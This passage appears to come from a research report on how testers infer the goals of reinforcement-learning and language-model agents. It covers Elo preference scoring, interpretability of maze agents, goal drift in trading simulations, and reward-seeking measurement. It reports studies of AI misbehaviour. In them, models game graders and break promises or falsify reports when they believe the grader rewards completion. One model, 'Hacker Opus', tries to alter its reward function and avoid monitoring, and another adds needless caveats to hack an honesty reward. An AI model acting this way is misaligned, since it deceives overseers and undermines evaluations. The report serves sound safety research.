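The gap in the second row is 15.9. If these are natural logarithms, the path is about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture. But the successful walker in the last row also gets 0.9999, so this probability does not identify the goal. To identify the goal, the tester needs the posterior probability of each candidate, which is its prior weight times the probability it gives the path, scaled so that the posteriors add up to 1.

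After the agent has walked to the goal's old position several times, most of the probability should fall on that square. But only goals on the tester's list can receive any probability.

These results only check the method on clear cases. Langosco and colleagues constructed the paths themselves rather than taking them from trained networks, using shortest paths for the goal-seekers and mostly random steps for the failure. Real agents could be harder to classify. CoinRun is a difficult case because "press right, and jump when something is in the way" is a rule about what lies directly ahead, much like the rules that count as devices in the grid. With a slightly richer set of devices, the method might classify this agent, the best-known example of objective misgeneralisation, as a device. The result depends on which mechanical rules the tester allows, and there is no agreed list.

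### What the critic can and cannot show

Giving the critic different images shows which ones raise its estimate of future reward, but this may not directly measure the goal the agent has learned.

Langosco and colleagues tried this with 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than earlier, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also measured how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall appeared to affect it at least as much as the coin did, although they concede that the coin may still have had some influence.

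A tester who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected it to stop at the permeable wall, but it always ran through. Training helps explain the mismatch. An agent beside the end wall was always about to touch the coin, so a high estimate there was accurate, and no training image came from beyond the wall. The critic's estimates show which features it used to forecast reward, so they can suggest proxies to test. But the policy acts without the critic after training, so the tester still has to watch what the policy does.

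### Scoring preferences between pairs of objects

Brown and Young measured an agent's goal by the choices it made. In their 8-by-8 mazes, each square was a wall with probability 0.2. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The training goal was one of twelve objects: a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue.

They trained one agent on each of the twelve goals. They then trained copies of each agent a second time, each copy on one of eight red or black goals. This produced 96 more agents, making the 108 mentioned earlier. Another 190 trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then tested every agent on the 276 pairs of objects described earlier, with 100 episodes per pair, or about 8.2 million episodes in all.

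"Sequential" in the title of Brown and Young's paper refers to successive training stages, not long tasks. The discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away counted for only 8% of its value. The study is evidence about how training history shapes an agent's goal, but it does not test whether the agent keeps that goal over a long run.

To summarise the choices, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of two objects for a given agent, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

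$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If A leads B by 200 points, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time. If B also leads C by 200 points, A leads C by 400, and the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. The scores are testable because choices between some pairs yield predictions about others.

Episodes can also end with the agent reaching neither object. Brown and Young treated "neither" as a third competitor and split each result into three comparisons. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. A then beats both B and "neither" by 75% to 25%, and B ties with "neither". They set the score of "neither" to zero, so a negative score means the agent usually fails to reach the object or ignores it.

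They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used those scores to predict the rest. The predictions were 89.73% accurate (rounded to 90% earlier), compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy figure excludes pairs in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

The agents' choices therefore come close to a consistent ranking, but an object can rank low for reasons unrelated to goals. Black objects scored lowest on average, and the maze walls were also black, so the agents may have had trouble distinguishing them from the walls. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's vanishing lines raised the same problem.

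### Which features won, and which goals lasted

Agents generally preferred shape to colour, and the cross was the strongest feature, but the diamond was an exception. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Some agents kept their first goal after a second stage of training. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still favoured blue things and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Brown and Young compared such agents with others whose first goal lacked the feature in question, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted across their two-stage agents.

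The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it gained little from learning the shape. Reversing the order of goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably, but order had no strong effect when the goals had no feature in common.

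### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences without observing the agent, using only its training history. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a vector $w$ of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ describes how easily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is

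$$p = \frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}.$$

The method simulates a training stage by adjusting $w$ in small steps to increase $J = p + \tau\,h(p)$ for that stage's goal. The term $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome. It is largest when $p$ is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The second stage starts from the final $w$ of the first. Without a distractor, a simulation with no limit on its length would settle where $v = 1/\tau$. Brown and Young's fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives $v = 1.43$ and $p = 81\%$.

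A simplified calculation shows why this reproduces the observed patterns. In it, all features gain value equally easily, no feature affects another, and everything starts at zero.

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

At the start of the second stage in the last row, the red cross already has a value of 0.72 because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.72, dividing it between red and the cross shape. Red's value therefore rises, and the cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

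The full model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 87.71% of pairs. When Brown and Young excluded episodes that ended with neither object, accuracy fell to 79.03%. Excluding those episodes cannot change which object the model rates as more likely. The drop presumably comes from pairs where the agent seldom reached either object, since a small difference there can now look like a clear preference.

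Both percentages come from the same agents Brown and Young used to fit the model. But when they held back a quarter of the training histories, the average prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing. A model they fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents far better than guessing did.

The full model reached 87.71%, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last training goal, so earlier goals clearly matter. A version that used all the goals but ignored their order reached 87.10%. Order therefore adds little to prediction overall, although it has real effects in particular cases.

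A tester could use such a model to decide which proxies to check first. They would need a new model, though, because this one applies only to one network design and one type of maze, with one random seed per training history. Fitting it also required training hundreds of agents, which would be too expensive for a large system.

### The detour test

A choice between two objects shows which one the agent favours, but not what it would give up to get it. An agent may also collect a proxy only because it lies on the way to the intended goal. In a detour test, the tester therefore places the proxy away from the shortest route to that goal and varies the extra distance.

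Suppose, in another invented example, that the warehouse robot is carrying a parcel and a spare trolley stands in a side aisle. The robot fetches the trolley in 90 runs out of 100 when that takes 2 extra steps, in 60 when it takes 10, and in 5 when it takes 30. When the aisle has no trolley, the robot enters it in only 2 runs out of 100, which rules out a simple preference for that route. Getting the trolley is evidently one of the robot's goals, but the robot usually forgoes it when the detour is long.

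How much reward an agent loses by taking a detour depends on the reward function used in training. Langosco and colleagues saw agents take detours for useless keys in Keys and Chests, but these detours lost the agents little reward, so training had hardly discouraged them. In Brown and Young's mazes, ten extra steps would cancel out the reward for reaching the goal, so an agent that took a detour of that length would provide much stronger evidence about which goal it had learned.

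A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, contains a result close to a detour test. The agent trained in Heist, a game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researcher then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in about 93% of trials.

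A detour to collect a key doesn't show whether the agent has learned to pursue keys or is acting as if there were still a lock to open. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the general problem that an agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. The researchers decoded a language model's internal map of a grid and checked whether its moves made sense on that map. For the Heist agent, a tester could at least vary how visible the missing locks are, for example by showing open doors where the locks used to be.

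### Looking inside a maze agent

The most detailed inspection so far is of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) first examined the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. In these mazes the agent has to turn off the route to the corner to reach the cheese, so counting only them excludes most cases where it touches the cheese by accident.

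The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so calling it "a corner-seeking agent" would be wrong for most of them. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close. Straight-line distance mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps, which is odd because the agent has to walk around walls. They conclude that the agent has at least two goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

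Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's location.

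Changing a single number out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. But the agent sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than any edit, so there must be other cheese-related circuits that the researchers did not find.

These channels may form part of a drive towards cheese, or they may only record where the cheese is, while another part of the network determines whether the agent goes there. The second reading fits the agent's tendency to ignore distant cheese. Someone who found these channels and concluded that the agent's goal was cheese would have missed that it also heads for the corner, for which Mini and colleagues identified no corresponding channels.

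Using differences between whole patterns of activity worked better. One was the difference between the layer's activity with cheese in a maze and its activity without it. Subtracting this difference while the agent was running made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right" pattern made the agent more likely to go to that corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. So each pattern could make the agent either more or less likely to pursue a goal, but not both.

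The Heist thesis found no dedicated channels of this kind. In the agent it studied, the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials, although it normally took the blue one first. Simple classifiers trained on another layer could identify the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy. That comes close to reading a goal from a network, but the researcher already knew the order of the targets in this game. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* also warns that steering may use a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses.

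Inspection is much easier if the policy is readable from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains a policy as a decision tree, a series of simple tests on what the agent observes. In one small grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and the researchers then tested this in environments with the goal and lava in other places. This example does not show whether readable trees remain practical for long, complicated tasks.

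### When two goals agree in every test

Suppose one warehouse robot delivers parcels to the bay on the label, and another delivers them to whichever bay the supervisor's screen shows. In every test the screen is correct. The posterior odds between the two goals, $R$ and $R'$, are

$$\frac{\eta(R \mid \tau)}{\eta(R' \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid R)}{p(\tau \mid R')} \cdot \frac{\eta(R)}{\eta(R')}$$

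If both goals lead to the same behaviour, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds stay the same however many deliveries the tester watches. Elo scores and detours do not help, since they are calculated from the same behaviour. The tester needs a case where the screen is wrong, or another kind of evidence, such as the robot's training history or internal activity.

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects perfectly: the first succeeds in 40% of patients and the second in 60%. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the system has seen. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these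 patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%. An observer who knows that the system's goal is to maximise success still cannot tell which treatment it will choose. The paper shows that behaviour can sometimes rule out certain decisions, especially when the new condition was already common in the data, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

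Developers face the same difficulty when they select agents by their behaviour in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a system that answers questions about the weather, including some whose answers its developers cannot observe. The system might report what it believes or what the evaluators would accept as true, and both policies earn full reward as long as the evaluators are right. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem concerns only honesty, and it does not estimate how often training would go wrong. It also does not rule out strategies that use evidence from inside the network.

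## Testing language-model agents over long tasks

A language-model agent gets its goals from two sources. Training gives it general tendencies, such as being helpful or making tests pass, and the operator gives it a particular task in the *system prompt*, the instructions at the start of a run. During the run, the agent also works from its *context*, a growing record of messages, tool outputs and its own earlier replies.

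An agent may depart from its instructions late in a run because its goal has drifted, or because a goal it learned in training has only then begun to affect its behaviour. Clearing the context could correct drift, but it would not remove the learned goal.

### Finding the cause of a late departure

In the earlier warehouse example, the language model at the dispatch desk is told to meet deadlines but starts holding urgent parcels until the lorries are full. The tester saves the state of the warehouse just before the first such decision, including the orders, the lorries and the time, and then tries four changes.

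1. Repeat the decision in a fresh context. A new copy of the agent receives the same instructions and a plain description of the saved state, but none of the earlier messages. The tester should write the description, because the agent's own summary could pass the drift on.
2. Vary the history. The tester can shorten it, replace it with neutral text of the same length, or use the record of an agent that kept to its instructions.
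3. Restate the goal just before the decision and leave the history in place.
4. Change the cues that the task is graded. One version removes any mention of scores, tests or reviewers, and another adds them.

Each version needs many runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. With 50 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two percentages is at most 10 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of two agents holds the urgent parcel, using invented numbers.

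| Version | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original history | 80% | 80% |
| Fresh context | 8% | 76% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 12% | 78% |
| Goal restated | 30% | 72% |
| Grading cues removed | 78% | 14% |

Agent A has drifted because of what its history contains, as neutral text of the same length has little effect. Agent B holds the parcel whatever its history, as long as it sees signs of grading. It probably learned in training that graders give full lorries higher scores.

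Real results could be harder to interpret. The fresh copy starts with the warehouse in its current state, so if the only fast lorry has already left, even a faithful agent will miss the deadline. The tester has to check that the right decision is still possible. Restating the goal also gives the agent a new instruction, which could override a learned preference for one decision without removing that preference.

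The two causes can also combine. A history full of messages about fuel costs might affect only a model whose training already inclined it to save fuel. A fresh copy without that history would behave well, and the tester would blame the history alone. Giving the same history to a differently trained model can show whether the first model was unusually susceptible.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

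The trading experiment by Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each acted as a portfolio manager at a fictional firm, instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing one quarter of a year, the model received new prices and could buy and sell stocks through simulated tools. Different stocks suited each goal, so a model's purchases showed which goal it was following.

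In one setting, the agent spent 30 steps under pressure to change its goal. It read news of successful competitors, complaints from stakeholders and employees, and distracting technical questions. Once it had departed from its goal, it also received favourable news about its new strategy. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

In another setting, the agent had to change goals by itself. Arike and colleagues instructed it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, as a means to reducing emissions later, and then to switch back to reducing emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). They then measured the agent's behaviour over 10 further steps, with or without pressure to keep pursuing profit. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

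They compared each run with a baseline run that had neither pressure nor a temporary goal. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that went into the right stocks in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ the corresponding share in the test, the score for drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that puts 90% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 65% in the test scores 0.25. A similar score for inaction compares the share of the portfolio still in the wrong stocks at the end of each run. Both scores count differences in the opposite direction as zero, so random variation alone can produce a positive average. If an agent doesn't drift, but the difference between its baseline and test runs varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average score will be about 0.02, so very small scores are weak evidence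 of drift.

When agents were under pressure and the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the drift under the plain prompt may have been reasonable because the instructions were incomplete, and a fund manager who hears that stakeholders care about emissions might well take this into account.

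Training may also have contributed. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train such models to value. The greater drift away from profit could also reflect the models' preferences, although the researchers could not rule out that differences in the messages' wording caused it.

The stronger prompt did not reliably prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction. Under the plain prompt, it had been one of the two worst models when the goal was profit. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. For example, after a temporary phase without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost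 only the right stocks but often failed to sell the wrong ones, which a test of the agent's actions alone would miss.

Arike and colleagues also asked each agent to state its goal at the end. In the setting that combined switching and pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the competing goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. The agents' answers agreed well with the drift scores, but the experiment gave the agents no incentive to misreport.

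To find out why longer temporary phases caused more drift, the researchers changed the history in three ways, using phases of up to 32 steps:

- They replaced the temporary phase with one message that repeated a single token to the same length. Drift was much lower except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score, so length alone explained little.
- They kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift increased with the number of such replies, which could mean that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copies random strings cannot trade, and so gets the maximum drift score. That would be a capability failure, and it says little about the agent's goal.
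- They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue GPT-4o mini's runs and vice versa. GPT-4o mini drifted less than in its own runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted through action for the first time. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

Arike and colleagues think copying is the main cause, but call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive. They also advise against using their simulation to compare later models. By 2025, agents could complete some tasks that take a human expert an hour, producing millions of tokens, so a test that finds no problem in 100,000 tokens covers only a small part of such a run.

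### Drift inherited from another agent

In March 2026, Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When the goal was profit, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

Each newer model then continued, for 10 steps, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. All the models continued the same run, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to other histories.

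Taking over after a long temporary phase was harder. After GPT-4o mini had completed a 32-step temporary phase and 10 further steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within the next 10 steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agents were instructed to use the whole budget. Failing to sell the wrong stocks is weaker evidence of a changed goal than continuing to buy them would be.

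The newer models had inherited both GPT-4o mini's messages and its portfolio. The fresh-context test can separate the effects of the two. If a new copy with the same portfolio but no messages sells the stocks that don't fit its goal, the messages are the more likely cause of the drift.

Menon and colleagues used a different drift score, which rates the portfolio at each step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{money in the right stocks} - \text{money in the wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}$$

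Unlike the 2025 cumulative score, this score returns to zero if the agent fully recovers. However, a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because an agent gets it whether it splits its money equally or invests nothing.

A model's own history can also keep it pursuing an old goal. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers edited the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched. The researchers did not announce the edit, so the models that continued may not have detected it.

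A short test by Menon and colleagues, in which a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, did not reliably predict which models would drift in long tests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, in line with their resistance to drift. But Qwen3-235B had the next-best result, although it had readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly, although it had been more resilient than Qwen in several of the long tests.

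The effect of an inherited history also depended heavily on the environment. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent was instructed to put insured patients first, while deaths in the queue and messages from administrators pushed it to treat the most serious cases first. They measured drift as the share of patient pairs that the agent put in the wrong order under its instructions. An agent that treated the sickest patients first would score badly, although many people would prefer its behaviour, so a bad score indicates disobedience that is not necessarily harmful.

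### Agents that learn to follow the grader

Modern language models go through a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where an automatic *grader* checks the result. An agent can earn high reward by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader will accept. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the latter *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

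In this report's terms, "do what the grader rewards" is an unusually persistent proxy objective. More varied levels taught the CoinRun agent to look for the coin because running right no longer earned the reward. But with an accurate grader, a reward-seeker earns full reward by doing the right thing in every new training task, so adding tasks creates no training pressure to change its objective.

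Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt tells a model that the grader and the user want different things, the model sometimes recognises this as a test and chooses whatever it thinks the evaluator wants to see. Removing or adding grading cues in the prompt, as in step 4 above, can therefore help find suspicious behaviour, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have the problem.

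They instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The two parties' preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it and adopt the style for their sake.

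Let $p$ be the share of responses that use a given style in the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and $q$ the share in the copy that learned that the other party prefers it. The measure compares the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The value uses odds rather than percentages because a strong effect can look small in percentages when a style is already very common or very rare.

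To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had not learned its goal well, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the sign of a single score. Comparing scores between versions of one model is safer, and by that comparison the training had shifted the model towards users, as intended.

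They then tested four checkpoints from a training run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader increased during training. The balance between the other parties changed less, which makes it less likely that the increase came only from later checkpoints learning the documents better. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and uncertain on a set of agentic programming exercises.

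Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Learned that the grader rewards completing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

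The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher in the left-hand column for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did in the left-hand column, so the large difference came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a task where the model could falsify a report.

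The late checkpoint's result comes close to objective misgeneralisation even by Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires that the model was capable of doing the right thing. It evidently was, since it kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. But the experiment doesn't show that the rewards in o3's training were correct. If some graders accepted cheating, the model could have learned to follow graders through reward hacking.

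Højmark and colleagues also found that reward hacking and reward-seeking can increase together. They tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. However, a model can also learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without responding to graders in general.

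*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The project did not replicate the effect. One small project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that this kind of training doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking.

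### Training on flawed tasks

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, they gave a version of Claude the worst training environments they could find and called the result "Hacker Opus". Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 80 environments that had previously allowed reward hacking. In later simulations, the model tried to change its own reward function and avoid monitoring, among other things. Anthropic's production models did not do this in the same tests.

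Astral Codex Ten reports that the model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus when hacking, benchmarks and grading were not involved. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers said that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

Qi and colleagues' training environments rewarded cheating, so the model's behaviour there was reward hacking. Its later behaviour, in tasks without those flaws, looks more like the result of a learned goal of satisfying graders. This does not fit the usual account of objective misgeneralisation, in which the training rewards are correct. Neither description of the experiment includes how often the model misbehaved, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

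The experiment shows why testers should run tasks both with and without grading cues. Evaluators often try to make a test look like ordinary use, in case the model behaves better when there are signs of a test. That precaution would have made Hacker Opus look safe, because it misbehaved when cues suggested it would be graded.

It is unclear how far such behaviour usually spreads. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this result with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code led it to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The blog also discusses the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist's hypothesis that quick habits, such as a clickbait style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while multi-step plans do not. The hypothesis would be reassuring for long tasks if true, but the evidence for it is mainly his everyday experience with two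 models.

Xataka also reports a case from Anthropic's regular training. In February 2026, a model called Mythos Preview was adding unnecessary caveats because they increased a reward meant to encourage honesty, which is reward hacking. It also wrote comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that supposedly had no reviewer. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment. It later reviewed its production environments and found problems in more than 10% of them.

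### Measuring how training strengthens a trait

These tests examine a model at particular points in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to study training itself. Trait Selection Decomposition is a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One example of a trait is how often a model considers its grader. The aim is to find which pressures strengthen a harmful trait, so that developers can change the cause.

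Until now, most arguments about such pressures have been qualitative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in its "behavioral selection model" that how much training favours a pattern of thought depends on how far the pattern causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and that the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was initially.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper on a similar question, uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be a response's score for some trait, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training update changes the probability of that response. The average score then changes by

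$$\Delta \bar{s} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance measures *selection*, the change caused by responses with the trait becoming more or less likely. The other term measures *transmission*, the change in the scores of the responses themselves. Transmission matters for traits inside the network because the same text can produce different internal activity after an update.

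Suppose half of a model's responses mention the grader. If an update makes each of these 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely, the covariance between mentioning the grader and the relative change in probability is 0.05, so the share that mention it rises to 55%. This can happen even if the reward doesn't depend on mentioning the grader, as long as successful responses happen to mention it more often.

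The researchers tested the equation by training a model on school mathematics problems and tracking features of its internal activity. They also ran a version in which the features' scores for a given response could not change, which left only selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, but the size and course of the change varied between features. This association is the more useful finding, because the Price equation is true by definition if $w$ and $s$ are exact. However, the version with fixed scores ran for only 20 training steps, and school mathematics is very different from the work of a long-running agent.

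A developer could use such measurements to notice early that a suspicious trait is spreading. However, the measurements cannot show which of two traits the reward is for if the traits always occur together. For example, if the coin is always at the end of the level, "reached the coin" and "reached the end" have the same covariance with reward.

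## How a hierarchical agent works and what it can change about the learned goal

In a hierarchical agent, the upper level decides what to do next, and the lower level works out how to do it, one action at a time. Whether this division changes the goal the agent learns depends largely on which reward each level receives. The two main designs, options and manager with worker, assign these rewards differently.

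### Options

The options design comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a course of action that can last many steps, such as opening a door or docking with a battery charger. It has three parts, shown here for the warehouse robot's option "carry the parcel to bay 4":

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the agent may start the option (any state where the robot holds a parcel);
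- a policy, which chooses the elementary actions while the option lasts (drive along the aisles towards bay 4);
- a *termination condition*, the probability that the option ends in each state (1 at bay 4 and 0 elsewhere).

The upper level picks one of the available options based on the current state. The option's policy then chooses every action until the option ends, when the upper level picks again. An elementary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so designers can let the upper level pick from both elementary actions and longer options.

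In the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, every decision takes one step. Options take varying numbers of steps, so Sutton and colleagues use a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which the next state, the reward and the time taken all depend only on the current state and the option chosen. If the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and the option ends $k$ steps later, the option-level reward is

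$$R(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\right].$$

If an option lasts $k$ steps, the value of whatever follows it is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, an option that delivers it on its 10th step is worth 0.91, and one that delivers it on its 25th step is worth 0.79.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave a planning method eight ready-made options, each of which took the agent from a room to one of its hallways. They first placed the goal in a hallway. With elementary actions, correct estimates of future reward spread outwards from the goal by one square per round of calculation. With the hallway options, correct estimates covered all four rooms after two rounds. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room, the method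 needed the elementary actions as well, because the hallway options only led to hallways.

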